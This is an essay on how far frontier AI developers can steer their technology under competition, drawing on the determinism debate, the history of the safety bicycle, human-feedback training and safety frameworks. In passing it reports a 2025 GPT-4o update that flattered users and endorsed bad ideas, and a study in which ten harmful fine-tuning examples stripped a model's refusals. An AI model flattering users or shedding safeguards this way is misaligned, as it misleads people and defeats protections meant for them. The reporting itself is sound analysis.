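# How much room AI developers have to steer frontier AI under competition

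## What it means for an AI developer to steer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models and make most of the decisions that affect how dangerous they are: what to train, what to test for, when to release, and which requests a model should refuse. They make these decisions while competing for customers, investors and staff. Historians and sociologists of technology have argued for more than half a century over whether societies direct their technologies or mostly adapt to them. The question of how much an AI company decides for itself, and how much its rivals, investors and governments in effect decide for it, is a new case of that debate.

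### The developers and their choices

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as any general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use, so which models qualify changes as the best systems improve. Lawmakers wanted a firmer definition and based it on the amount of computing used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in EU law and 10^26, ten times as high, in California and New York. Because these thresholds are fixed, more companies cross them as computing gets cheaper, without coming any closer to the leaders.

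Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, described frontier AI as a race between two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Parekh put Anthropic's yearly revenue at current rates at about $81 billion, its value at roughly $1.2 trillion, and its commitments to spend on computing at $895 billion. The figures for OpenAI were about $70 billion, $1.25 trillion, and $750 billion. Each company has therefore committed more than ten times its current yearly revenue to computing and needs fast-growing sales to pay for it.

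More than two developers are probably competing at the frontier. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete as well. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta launched a family of models in October 2026 that the company says can compete at the frontier. Meta's claim at its own launch doesn't establish how the models rank, but a challenger some way behind can put pressure on a leader as easily as an equal can.

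A safety choice is a developer's decision to accept some cost, delay or limit to lower the risk of harm from its models. The earliest is whether to train a model at all or to wait. Later choices include when to release the model and to whom, and which safeguards to add, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Developers also choose what to promise in public. Waiting loses time against rivals. Filters use computing power and annoy customers whose harmless requests they block. A company usually gives up nothing on the day it makes a promise, though it may have to later.

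Companies collect many of their promises in a frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Google's Frontier Safety Framework grew out of the work of a team led by Allan Dafoe, who described that work in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The team tests models for dangerous capabilities, forecasts when new ones will arrive, and plans how to reduce the risk. A framework turns this work into an if-then rule. For example, a company might test each new model for the ability to help make a biological weapon. If a model scores above a set threshold, the company must add certain safeguards or withhold the model. Unless a law or an outside body intervenes, the company writes the rule, runs the test, interprets the result and can change the rule.

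### When a choice counts as evidence

A safety choice can end in three ways. It *holds* if the company keeps it despite a real disadvantage, is *weakened* if the company loosens its terms, and is *overridden* if the company drops it or others make it void. Suppose a company promises to test every model for ninety days before release, then a rival launches something better and customers start to leave. The choice holds if the company still waits the ninety days. It is weakened if the company cuts the period to thirty days, or exempts "minor updates" and then classifies most releases as minor. It is overridden if the company abandons the promise or a government orders immediate release.

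The most important part of the first definition is the requirement of "a real cost." A company that withholds a model it didn't want to sell gives up nothing, so observers learn nothing about what it would do under pressure. A promise to pause at some level of danger likewise involves no sacrifice, and reveals nothing about the company's behavior under pressure, until a model reaches that level. If corporate customers pay extra for a well-guarded model, the safeguards may do a lot of good, but the company is doing what its market rewards, so they don't show whether it could act against market pressure.

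Restraint by AI developers can look the same from outside as a lull in development. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote in August that the race seemed to have slowed and wondered whether this was a breather or something more. There was no formal agreement to pause. Unless someone can identify what a developer gave up that month, and to whom, the slowdown is weak evidence of how much room developers have to steer.

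### What there is to steer

A developer might steer its own models, its industry's practices, or the pace and direction of the technology as a whole. People often conflate these, but evidence of how much a developer can steer one does not show how much it can steer the others.

A developer steers most directly by controlling its own models, since nobody else trains them and it can refuse to release one. It can also influence industry practice through example, persuasion and shared rules. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry, and Siegler reports that other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Steering can also mean influencing the pace and direction of AI, which include when anyone first has a given capability and which kinds of AI arrive first. If a company holds back a model for six months but a rival releases its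 equal after two, the company has delayed the world's access to that capability by two months at most, even though it kept full control of its own model.

Dafoe, who studied technological change as a social scientist before joining Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that people's efforts to steer history don't simply add up, because effort in one direction can provoke a weaker or stronger opposing force. For example, when one producer cuts output, prices rise and draw in other producers. He is also cautious about the most popular plan for changing direction, differential technological development, which means developing safety technologies before the dangers they address arrive. His example is the seat belt, which someone could in principle have invented before the car. Doing this deliberately requires finding two workable paths that others are not already pursuing, then foreseeing where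 each leads. The first kind of insight is scarce because markets pay well for it, and the second is even harder. Dafoe nonetheless thinks the idea is important and considers AI safety research an example of it.

### Determinism and constructivism

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology follows its own course and society has little influence over it. Almost no one calls themselves a technological determinist. Dafoe says his graduate department at Cornell treated the label as a critic's term for a position that no serious person held. Earlier writers such as Lewis Mumford, who wrote of "the Machine", and Jacques Ellul, who wrote of "la technique", had invited the criticism by writing as if technology had aims of its own and people merely served them.

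The strongest form of determinism doesn't need any such being. It starts from regularities that outlast the people involved. For decades the number of transistors on a chip grew so steadily (Moore's law) that engineers could predict it years ahead, and AI developers now have scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the computing used to train it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe argues that the breakthrough in neural networks could not have come much earlier and was unlikely to come much later. Researchers knew how to train the networks by gradient descent, which means adjusting them in small steps to reduce their errors, long before computing was cheap enough to make the method very useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could have run the experiments. Determinists of this sort can grant that people choose all the time, but they say that other people making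 different choices would have ended up in roughly the same place. They can explain this by competition, which takes resources from groups that decline a useful technology, and by momentum, the growing difficulty of redirecting a system after people have invested in it.

Social constructivism is the view that the form a technology takes depends on the people and groups who argue over it. Its best evidence comes from detailed records of how technologies were built, which are full of dead ends, detours and rival visions. The people involved did not know how things would turn out, and a design that seems in hindsight the only one possible was one of several at the time. Constructivists also make a political argument. An executive who says "it will happen anyway" can act without answering for it, and citizens who believe the executive stop asking for alternatives. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars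 have long recognised the antidemocratic slant of determinism, and examines the social processes that lead people to see certain technologies as unavoidable. Constructivists can therefore explain why determinism feels true even where it is false. Dafoe replies that giving people a naive picture of what they can change does not help them, since they will spend their effort where the resistance is greatest.

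Dafoe also noticed that scholars who work close up, with interviews and case records, tend to conclude that decisions and ideas made the difference, while those who study long stretches of time tend to find that structure did. To explain how both can be right, he imagined a science of waves. One group of scientists studies how wind ripples the water, and another throws rocks in and measures the splash. A third person, whom the others consider a crank, has travelled the world and reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. He has no idea how the Moon could do this. The others are entitled to ask him, but they would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because they can't see it in a ripple.

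The comparison is generous to determinists, because everyone now knows the Moon pulls the tides, while it is disputed whether long-run patterns in technology have a cause of that kind. Dafoe accepts that the lack of a known mechanism is a challenge to anyone who reports such a pattern. His observation about method also matters for frontier AI, where the record of safety choices covers only a few years and consists mostly of announcements, policies and news reports. If he is right, people who read this close-up evidence will tend to see more choice than a historian will see in fifty years.

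### Where today's writers stand

*The future of AI is already written* (2025) makes a blunt determinist case about AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate entire jobs, argue that technologies form a tree that nobody designed, in which each discovery depends on earlier ones. Inventors reach a branch soon after it becomes reachable, often independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, both independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and civilisations with no contact arrived at similar basic technologies. The founders estimate that the computing power needed for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They conclude that humanity is less like a ship's captain than like a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay.

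The founders respond to two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say the United States could hold back nuclear power because coal, oil and gas could do the same job at nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Nobody has pursued human cloning, they say, but it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take many decades to give anyone an advantage. These replies leave a narrower law, that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

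That law is more believable than the opening claim but harder to test, because whenever a restraint has lasted, someone can find a substitute or a slow payoff in hindsight to explain it. Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence than the founders want. It shows that no single inventor was necessary, so one company's refusal would probably not keep a technology out of the world. It doesn't show what happens when every capable inventor faces the same rule, and a list of inventions leaves out whatever people decided not to invent.

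The founders' concessions matter more for AI developers than their headline claim. They concede that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate how people use it, and they claim only that the same technologies will come in "roughly" the same order and the same way. Most safety choices fall within the variation that "roughly" allows. A company could have no say over where the technology ends up and still decide whether a model ships in March or September, and with which safeguards.

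Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, calls the Mechanize view closer to faith than to law and replies that people have steered technology before. Like the Mechanize founders, Drago has an interest in the outcome, since he co-founded an AI company, Workshop Labs. He proposes building the AI equivalent of renewable energy, a powerful alternative that keeps a place for people. This is a form of differential technological development, and it faces the difficulties Dafoe raised, because somebody has to know that the alternative works and leads to a better outcome. Another critic, a self-described technodeterminist, accepts much of the determinism but doesn't share the optimism. *The future of AI is already written* ends by welcoming full automation, and *Water Above the Ocean* answers that if governments no longer depend on their citizens' labour, nothing guarantees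 those citizens good lives. The Mechanize founders need one argument that full automation is inevitable and a separate one that it is desirable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject determinism. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with large effects that take decades to arrive. They separate inventing new AI methods from making products, and both from the decisions of people and organisations to adopt them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, they argue that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI, and that many steps separate a new capability from its effect on society, so individuals, institutions and policymakers have many places to intervene. They infer that people need not worry so much about how fast capabilities grow.

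The two camps disagree less on that last subject than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor say that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects, and they cite a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that was strikingly accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its consequences. A determinist could accept all of this and still disagree with them about how much remains undecided once a capability exists. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the steering falls to hospitals, employers and regulators, though a developer still controls its safeguards and terms of release. Their argument is weakest for harms that could occur before any customer uses a model, such as the theft of a dangerous one, because most of the steps between a capability and its social effects come later.

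Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide participants in the debate over AI's future into transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society, and skeptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics dispute the forecasts, and strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. Fisher and Severini attribute the split mainly to beliefs about history: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead a forecast can reach, and whether innovation outruns the obstacles it meets. Their clearest example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth in the record of technology, and Theodore Modis, who sees S-curves that will level off. Well before its midpoint, an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so the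 data so far cannot settle the argument. Modis's method has also produced a wrong forecast. He once expected internet use to level off at around 72 per cent, and the American figure is now near 92.

Part of this is out of date, because Fisher and Severini finished their paper in January 2025, when a skeptic could still doubt that machines would do demanding intellectual work. By November 2026, Parekh could mention in passing models that help prove theorems and models that find software flaws faster than people do. It is still just as unclear how far ahead anyone can forecast.

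Fisher and Severini's most important claim for developers is that if transformative AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. People who think that such AI is coming, and that whoever gets there first will gain enormously, have every reason to hurry. On this account the pressure on a developer is real, but it consists partly of other people's expectations, which can change. Dafoe starts from competition rather than belief but reaches a similar view, that much of competition's effect comes from threats people have internalised, well before anyone carries one out. The two accounts predict the same behaviour most of the time. Their predictions would differ if the leading companies lost confidence that being first was decisive but still competed just as much. On both accounts, one company changing its mind alone would help little.

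## Interpretive flexibility and closure: how the bicycle was settled

The Victorian bicycle is the standard example in the constructivist literature, and it is also a case about safety. From the late 1870s to the early 1890s, a fast, dangerous machine competed in Britain with lower, safer ones, and a safer one won. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) used the case to argue that there is never a single best way to design a machine, because the people with a stake in it want different things. If this is right, a company that wants a safer design to win has to find out what those people want, which may not be safety.

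### Groups, meanings and settlement

The sociologists Pinch and Bijker took their method from studies of scientific controversies. Sociologists who study these controversies try to explain why scientists accepted one claim and rejected another without assuming that a claim won because it was true. Pinch and Bijker likewise don't explain a design's success by saying that it worked, since people were still arguing about what counted as working.

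A *relevant social group* is a set of people, organised or not, who all attach the same meaning to an artefact. Riders and manufacturers qualify, and so do people who reject the bicycle. Pinch and Bijker include the "anti-cyclists", who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. Groups matter because they define which problems an artefact has. On this view, a bicycle that throws its rider over the handlebars has a safety problem only if some group considers that a problem.

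*Interpretive flexibility* is the state in which different groups see different problems and uses in the same technology, so that several designs remain open. Pinch and Bijker claim that these different meanings lead engineers to build different machines. This is harder to show than that a television means different things in different homes.

*Closure* is the end of that openness, when the groups treat one design or meaning as settled. Pinch and Bijker also speak of stabilisation, which comes in degrees and can be further along in one group than in another. They suggest measuring it roughly by how much explanation people attach to a name. In 1879 nobody could have ordered a "safety bicycle" without describing it. By 1898 everyone understood the name to mean a low-wheeled machine with a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. The measure is rough because patents contain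 more explanation than handbooks, however settled the design.

### From the high-wheeler to the safety bicycle

On the high-wheeler, or "Ordinary", the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so one turn of the pedals moved the bicycle forward by the circumference of the wheel. A rider already pedalling as fast as he could needed a bigger wheel to go faster. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892, one of the last of its kind, had a 56-inch wheel and covered about four and a half metres per turn.

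Its riders were young men "of means and nerve", in a phrase Pinch and Bijker quote, and they rode for sport. Herlihy's *Bicycle The History* also describes an expensive, intimidating machine that gave joy to privileged young men. Women and older men saw a dangerous machine, because the rider sat almost directly above the centre of the wheel and usually went over the handlebars if it hit a brick. Women weren't supposed to ride it at all. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not sinful in itself and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church.

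Each view of the machine led to its own line of designs. Makers who wanted speed enlarged the front wheel. Makers who worried about falls lowered it, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front. The Xtraordinary (1878) and the Facile (1879) were modified high-wheelers. Lawson's Bicyclette, also from 1879, had a fairly low front wheel and a chain that drove the back one. A chain lets a small wheel go as fast as a large one, because its gearing can turn the wheel more than once for each turn of the pedals. A 28-inch wheel that turns twice goes as far as a 56-inch wheel that turns once.

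Lawson's Bicyclette looks in hindsight like the ancestor of every modern bicycle, but at the time it was considered ugly and "crocodile-like", and it failed commercially. Meanwhile, manufacturers sold some of the modified high-wheelers that later histories treat as curiosities. Pinch and Bijker emphasize this contrast. A historian who draws a straight line from the high-wheeler through the Bicyclette to the present has to leave out most of what cyclists could buy in the 1880s.

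John Kemp Starley's chain-driven safeties of 1885 sold well, but their small wheels shook the rider even on the best roads, so manufacturers put springs into frames, saddles and steering bars. John Boyd Dunlop used an air-filled tyre to address the shaking. According to Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre*, he experimented on his son's tricycle and patented the idea in 1888. The patent later turned out to be invalid because someone had applied a similar idea to carriages forty years earlier.

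Hardly anyone liked the air tyre. A reviewer at the Stanley cycle show, who had not tried it, predicted that it would be hard to keep inflated and would slip sideways on mud. The reviewer added that its looks alone would keep it out of general use. Messenger boys laughed at the "sausage tyre". Sporting cyclists had no reason to want it, because they rode large wheels, and vibration was a problem on small ones.

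On 18 May 1889 Willie Hume, captain of a Belfast cycling club, raced on air tyres at the Queen's College Sports and won all four of his events. Soon afterwards he won all but one of the cycling events at a meeting in Liverpool. Pinch and Bijker report that spectators laughed at the tyre until they saw how fast it was. Before long, handicappers had to give high-wheelers a considerable start against low machines with air tyres. In 1890 a single rider on air tyres won every British championship for safety bicycles. High-wheelers had separate championships for a while, but hardly anyone entered them in 1892, and the organisers dropped them the next year.

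### Two ways to end an argument

Pinch and Bijker describe two of the ways closure can happen. In *rhetorical closure*, somebody announces that the problem is solved, and enough people believe it. Their clearest example comes from physics. In 1967 Robert Dicke reported that the Sun is slightly flattened at the poles, which threatened one of the main successes of Einstein's theory of gravity. Henry Hill's later measurement contradicted Dicke's. Whenever the question came up again, physicists cited Hill, and nobody looked for flaws in his experiment. Pinch and Bijker say that in such cases the wider community finds the decisive result more convincing than the few specialists who know its weaknesses do.

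Pinch and Bijker's bicycle example is less convincing. They cite an advertisement that promised "almost absolute safety" on the Facile, although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position still made it dangerous. They present this as an attempt to end the argument over the high-wheeler by declaring it safe. But the advertisement opens with the question of why cyclists risk their lives on "high Machines". The manufacturer was conceding that the full-sized high-wheeler was dangerous in order to sell a lower one. The argument over safety went on for years afterwards, so at most the advertisement shows a manufacturer trying and failing to achieve closure.

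The air tyre is an example of *closure by redefinition of the problem*. Its supporters never persuaded the sportsmen that vibration mattered. The sportsmen accepted the tyre because they saw in races that it solved a problem they already had, how to go as fast as possible. The general public accepted it for the same reason. Pinch and Bijker add that speed on a track was not the natural test of a bicycle. A smooth track is unlike a country road, and someone might reasonably have cared more about comfort or brakes. The races decided the matter because cyclists already treated racing as the test.

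Pinch and Bijker don't explain how a third group, the engineers, came to accept the tyre. That account would be useful because the engineers were the ones who thought the tyre would make a slippery machine more slippery.

### How far speed explains it

The safer bicycle won in large part because it was also faster. Lawson introduced a safety bicycle in 1879, but few people bought it. Sportsmen took up safety bicycles later, when air tyres made them faster. Dunlop had designed the tyre for comfort, and some engineers thought it dangerous. Women and older men got a bicycle they could ride partly because young men wanted to win races.

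Starley's safeties sold well for about three years before Dunlop's patent, so many buyers wanted a low bicycle before it won any races on air tyres. High-wheelers could have air tyres too, as the Rudge Ordinary of 1892 did, but racers abandoned them anyway. The tyre probably helped the low bicycle more because rough ground had affected small wheels more, and once that handicap was gone, a chain and gears could match the big wheel's speed. Race results therefore explain why sportsmen switched to the safety, and why they did so quickly, but they explain less about everyone else, who might have settled on it anyway, only later.

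The example of the tyre suggests that anyone promoting a safety measure could look for an influential group with a problem of its own that the measure would also solve.

### Power, facts and a reopened design

That claim depends heavily on the phrase "has influence", which critics have said Pinch and Bijker never explain. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that the theory treats the groups around a technology as equals and assumes that every group with a stake takes part. They trace the point partly to the political theorist Langdon Winner, who in 1993 called this a pluralist picture of society, in which many groups bargain and none dominates. Winner also complained that constructivists study the origins of technologies and neglect their effects on people.

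Klein and Kleinman find the same fault in the method. Bijker's later advice to researchers was to interview a few participants, ask them which groups mattered, interview those, and so on until no new names came up. Nobody names a group that was shut out early, so the researcher never learns that it was missing or why. Klein and Kleinman also object that Bijker says closure came by consensus but doesn't explain why one group's meaning prevailed over another's. In his account of electric lighting, he observes that patents gave Edison's company a strong position, without asking what makes a patent a source of strength or who can afford to defend one. Klein and Kleinman would begin with structures, meaning rules of play that give some actors more resources than others before any argument starts.

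Constructivists have conceded some of this criticism. When the sociologist Stewart Russell made a similar one in the 1980s, Pinch and Bijker answered in *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology* that they had "no serious quarrel" with his general approach. They said they had passed over much of the work he cited because they wanted empirical studies that took the content of technology seriously. In 1995 Bijker added the idea of a technological frame, the shared goals, theories, testing procedures and model examples that both guide and narrow a group's thinking. Klein and Kleinman call the frame an important first step but think Bijker brought in power too late and too vaguely.

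The history of the bicycle supports the critics. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, points out that women and elderly men made up more than half of the adult population, yet Pinch and Bijker say almost nothing about who they were, how many of them cycled or what class they came from. Young men with money owned the machines and rode in the races that tested them. The other groups did have some influence. Several makers showed safety bicycles adapted for women in 1890, and *Cycling and Gender* credits women, as buyers and inventors, with driving many of the changes in bicycles and clothing. But for about a decade, the people most worried about falling off had the least say in how the high-wheeler developed.

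Historians of the bicycle have a different complaint, that the story is wrong in its details. Nick Clayton, who edited a journal for collectors of old bicycles, opened a 1999 conference in Nijmegen with a paper called "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum". In the published proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie call it a "devastatingly detailed" exposure of Bijker's historical inaccuracies and look forward to his response. Bijker and Pinch responded in print in 2002, defending the approach. Errors of detail matter in a theory built up from close detail, and Clayton's charge is a good reason not to rely on any single anecdote in the 1984 paper. The outline of the tyre's success is more reliable, because racing records support it independently, from Hume's wins in Belfast to the end of the high-wheeler's championships.

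Rosen mainly examines whether closure lasts. In the early 1970s a small group of riders in Marin County, California, began racing down Mount Tamalpais on bicycles they had built from parts found in backyards. They favoured the frames of old Schwinn Excelsiors, heavy children's bicycles from the 1930s to the 1950s that could survive the descent. Members of the group began selling purpose-built bicycles in 1979, a mass-produced model followed in 1981, and by late 1982 the big component makers were supplying complete sets of parts. Cyclists and builders were again arguing about frame angles and lengths, which had been largely settled since the early twentieth century.

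The same process then happened again on a smaller scale. The Californian frame had slack angles, including a head angle of 68 degrees, and a wheelbase of about 44 inches. It was stable downhill but hard to steer uphill. Riders in the logging country of the Northwest, who had to get over small logs, wanted a steeper, shorter frame, and builders made one. By about 1989 most makers had converged on a head angle of 71 degrees and a wheelbase of 41 or 42 inches.

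Rosen uses the case to show that closure is provisional and that the reasons for reopening lie in wider changes in society and industry, which Pinch and Bijker had left for later. Much of the design stayed closed, however, as mountain bikes kept most of the safety bicycle's features, including the chain to the rear wheel and the air tyres. In *Rethinking Bicycle Histories*, Cox (2018) notes the irony that Pinch and Bijker meant their theory to discredit stories of steady progress towards one best design, yet popular accounts now cite the "stabilisation" of the safety bicycle as the point where the machine's history ended.

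### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback is AI's closest parallel to the air tyre. It began as safety research. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a way to give an AI system a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements.

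Five years later OpenAI applied the method to language models, which could write fluently but often ignored what a user had asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They trained it so that a larger gap between two scores meant a person was more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, they trained the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its behavior before this step.

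People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, even when GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. The new models also made up facts less often and, when told to be respectful, produced about a quarter less toxic text, but they did no better on tests of bias. The safety method made the product much better, and for the largest model it took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT in November 2022, and the other leading developers adopted it or something close to it.

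Different groups interpreted the training differently, as groups had with the tyre. Safety researchers saw a way to convey intentions too complicated to specify. Product teams saw a way to make models do what customers asked. Some users saw censorship, because the training also taught models to refuse requests. A fair number of safety researchers came to see it as a mask, because a model that learns to produce answers people approve of has not necessarily learned anything else. The market adopted the product teams' interpretation. This looks like closure by redefinition, as with Dunlop's tyre. But Dunlop's supporters promoted the tyre as a cure for vibration and were surprised when it succeeded because it was fast, whereas OpenAI's researchers reported from the start that the training made models both more useful and better behaved.

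The spread of human feedback is weaker evidence of room to steer than it seems, because no developer gave up much by adopting it. It does show that safety researchers at one or two companies could change how a whole industry trains its models. Some critics think they changed it for the worse, by making language models saleable sooner and drawing more money into the race. Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, answered in 2023 that simpler methods, such as training only on good examples, would have brought most of the commercial benefit anyway. If so, the safety researchers did not speed up the industry or change its direction very much, at least in terms of the product. The argument depends on what developers would have done without the method, which nobody can observe.

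Winning on someone else's terms also has a drawback, because the technology is then judged by those terms. After racers adopted the air tyre, it had to prove itself by speed on the track. Similarly, developers had a reason to train models to please customers once human feedback had become a way to do it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days and explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Safety researchers had devised training on human feedback to capture what people really want, but a small change in whose approval counted made the model worse at this.

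Nearly everyone now takes it for granted that a model goes through a further stage of training before customers use it, but what that stage should reward is still open. Developers have changed much of its content. In late 2022 Anthropic introduced a version in which a model, following a written list of principles, makes many of the judgements that contractors used to make. From 2024 developers put growing effort into training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

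### Safety frameworks: a settled form

Frontier safety frameworks, which are not products, spread almost as quickly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, many modelled on Anthropic's. Legislators in California and New York and the drafters of the EU's rules then built on the same kind of policy.

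This is probably because the form solved a different problem for each group, as the finished safety bicycle did for racers, women and older men. Safety researchers wanted companies to commit themselves before a dangerous model existed, when agreeing would be easier. Companies wanted to show governments and the public that they had a plan, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen of them promised to publish one. Legislators wanted rules that would not go out of date with each new model, and they could require the documents that companies were already writing. Publishing a framework also placed little burden on companies at first.

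By Pinch and Bijker's measure, the form of the frontier safety framework has stabilised, because a writer on AI policy can use the term and expect informed readers to picture the same kind of if-then policy. There is no such agreement about the contents, including what counts as "adequate safeguards". Companies and their critics still argue about which dangers a framework should cover, where the thresholds should lie and who should judge the tests. In February 2026 Anthropic redefined a threshold, removed some risks from its policy and dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund think it would be a mistake for the industry to settle on one approach too early.

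When frameworks share a settled form but their contents remain open, they can produce rhetorical closure, in which a company appears to have dealt with the problem because it has published a familiar kind of document. Williams and Freund describe something like this in the reception of Anthropic's pause commitment. Many people read the commitment as binding, although a footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund, who knew the document well, had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. Pinch and Bijker found the same pattern in the physics of the Sun, where specialists were doubtful while a wider public was reassured. The existence of similar documents at twelve companies is therefore good evidence that one developer's example can shape an industry's practice, but weak evidence that the practice restrains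 anyone.

Klein and Kleinman's objection also applies rather well to the frameworks. The companies that build the models wrote the first frameworks and chose which dangers and thresholds to include. The people who would be harmed if a threshold were too high took no part, and most of them have never read a framework. A historian who started from the companies and followed up the names they mentioned would probably not notice that these people were absent.

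### Closure when the product can be retrained

A developer can retrain a language model after release and replace it for every customer overnight, whereas a bicycle stays as it was built. This raises the question of whether a software design is ever closed in the way the safety bicycle was.

The definition of closure also fits AI. Pinch and Bijker call a design closed when the groups involved have stopped arguing about it, so a closed design can still change, as the mountain bike shows for physical products. AI differs from the bicycle in how hard it is to reopen a design and who can do it. Anyone in Marin County with some old parts could challenge the accepted bicycle, but only OpenAI can retrain the models it keeps on its own computers, except as far as it lets customers adjust them. It can decide to do so in an afternoon, and customers have no old version to fall back on, whereas a cyclist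 who still preferred his high-wheeler in 1893 could keep riding it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to the old model protested, but they depended on OpenAI to restore it, which it did within days for paying customers.

Being able to change a model after release can help or harm safety. The developer can correct a mistake quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering update, which no bicycle maker could have done for machines already on the road. It can remove a safeguard just as quickly, and so can some customers. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's own customisation service to retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than twenty cents. The model then complied with requests it had been trained to refuse. If a developer publishes a model's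 weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with the equipment can retrain it in the same way, and the developer cannot recall or change the copies.

The things that can settle in software, then, are mostly those around the model: the training stages engineers expect, the behaviour customers complain about losing, and the documents regulators ask for. These constrain a developer only to the extent that other people can tell when it departs from them. Users noticed the flattery in April 2025 within days because they were talking to the model. But customers couldn't see the change if a company made a dangerous-capability test easier to pass.

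## Technological momentum: how electric power systems became hard to redirect

A technology can be hard to change even while people are still arguing about it. For about twenty years before 1926, leading British engineers complained that the country's electricity came from hundreds of small suppliers with incompatible systems. Many politicians agreed, but little changed. What people had already built, bought and learned held back change, even though the argument was still open in Pinch and Bijker's sense. The American historian Thomas Hughes called this kind of resistance technological momentum, developing the idea in his histories of electric power.

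### Systems and their momentum

Hughes used "system" to mean all the parts that must work together to deliver a service, including people and institutions. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counts turbines, dynamos and high-voltage lines as parts of an electric power system, along with utility managers, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion. A system's environment is whatever affects it but lies outside its managers' control. The boundary between a system and its environment can move. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's theory, gives the example of large companies that buy their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions.

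*Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) summarises the phases Hughes thought such systems go through. Somebody invents and develops a device, others carry it to new places, and the system then grows, gains momentum and acquires a local style. The phases overlap and can come out of order. Different people take charge along the way, from inventors and engineers to managers and financiers.

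Systems grow unevenly, and Hughes called a part that lags and holds back the rest a *reverse salient*, after the military term for a stretch of front line that has fallen behind. One of his examples is the ship's magnetic compass, which iron hulls and electric motors disturbed just as longer-range guns made accurate bearings more important. The inventor Elmer Sperry responded with a gyrocompass, which needs no magnet. Established manufacturers were rarely willing to make his inventions, because they would have had to give up products in which they had already invested money and skill, so he often had to set up a company himself.

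Those manufacturers had momentum on a small scale. Hughes took the word from physics, where momentum is mass times velocity. A system's mass is its equipment and the organisations committed to it, and its velocity is its rate of growth. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a summary of his 1983 book, these systems resist change because engineers have learned particular ways of approaching problems, factories have tooled up to make particular machines, and banks depend financially on equipment already in place.

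The Bavarian engineer Oskar von Miller saw this happening before the First World War. Hughes's *Managing Change* describes how small utilities multiplied in Bavaria, each with its own voltage and frequency. Their operating engineers grew attached to the equipment they knew, and manufacturers designed generators to suit each customer. Von Miller warned legislators that it might soon be too late to build a regional system. He was too pessimistic. The Bavarian parliament approved his plan in the last months of the war, and the new network began carrying power in 1924.

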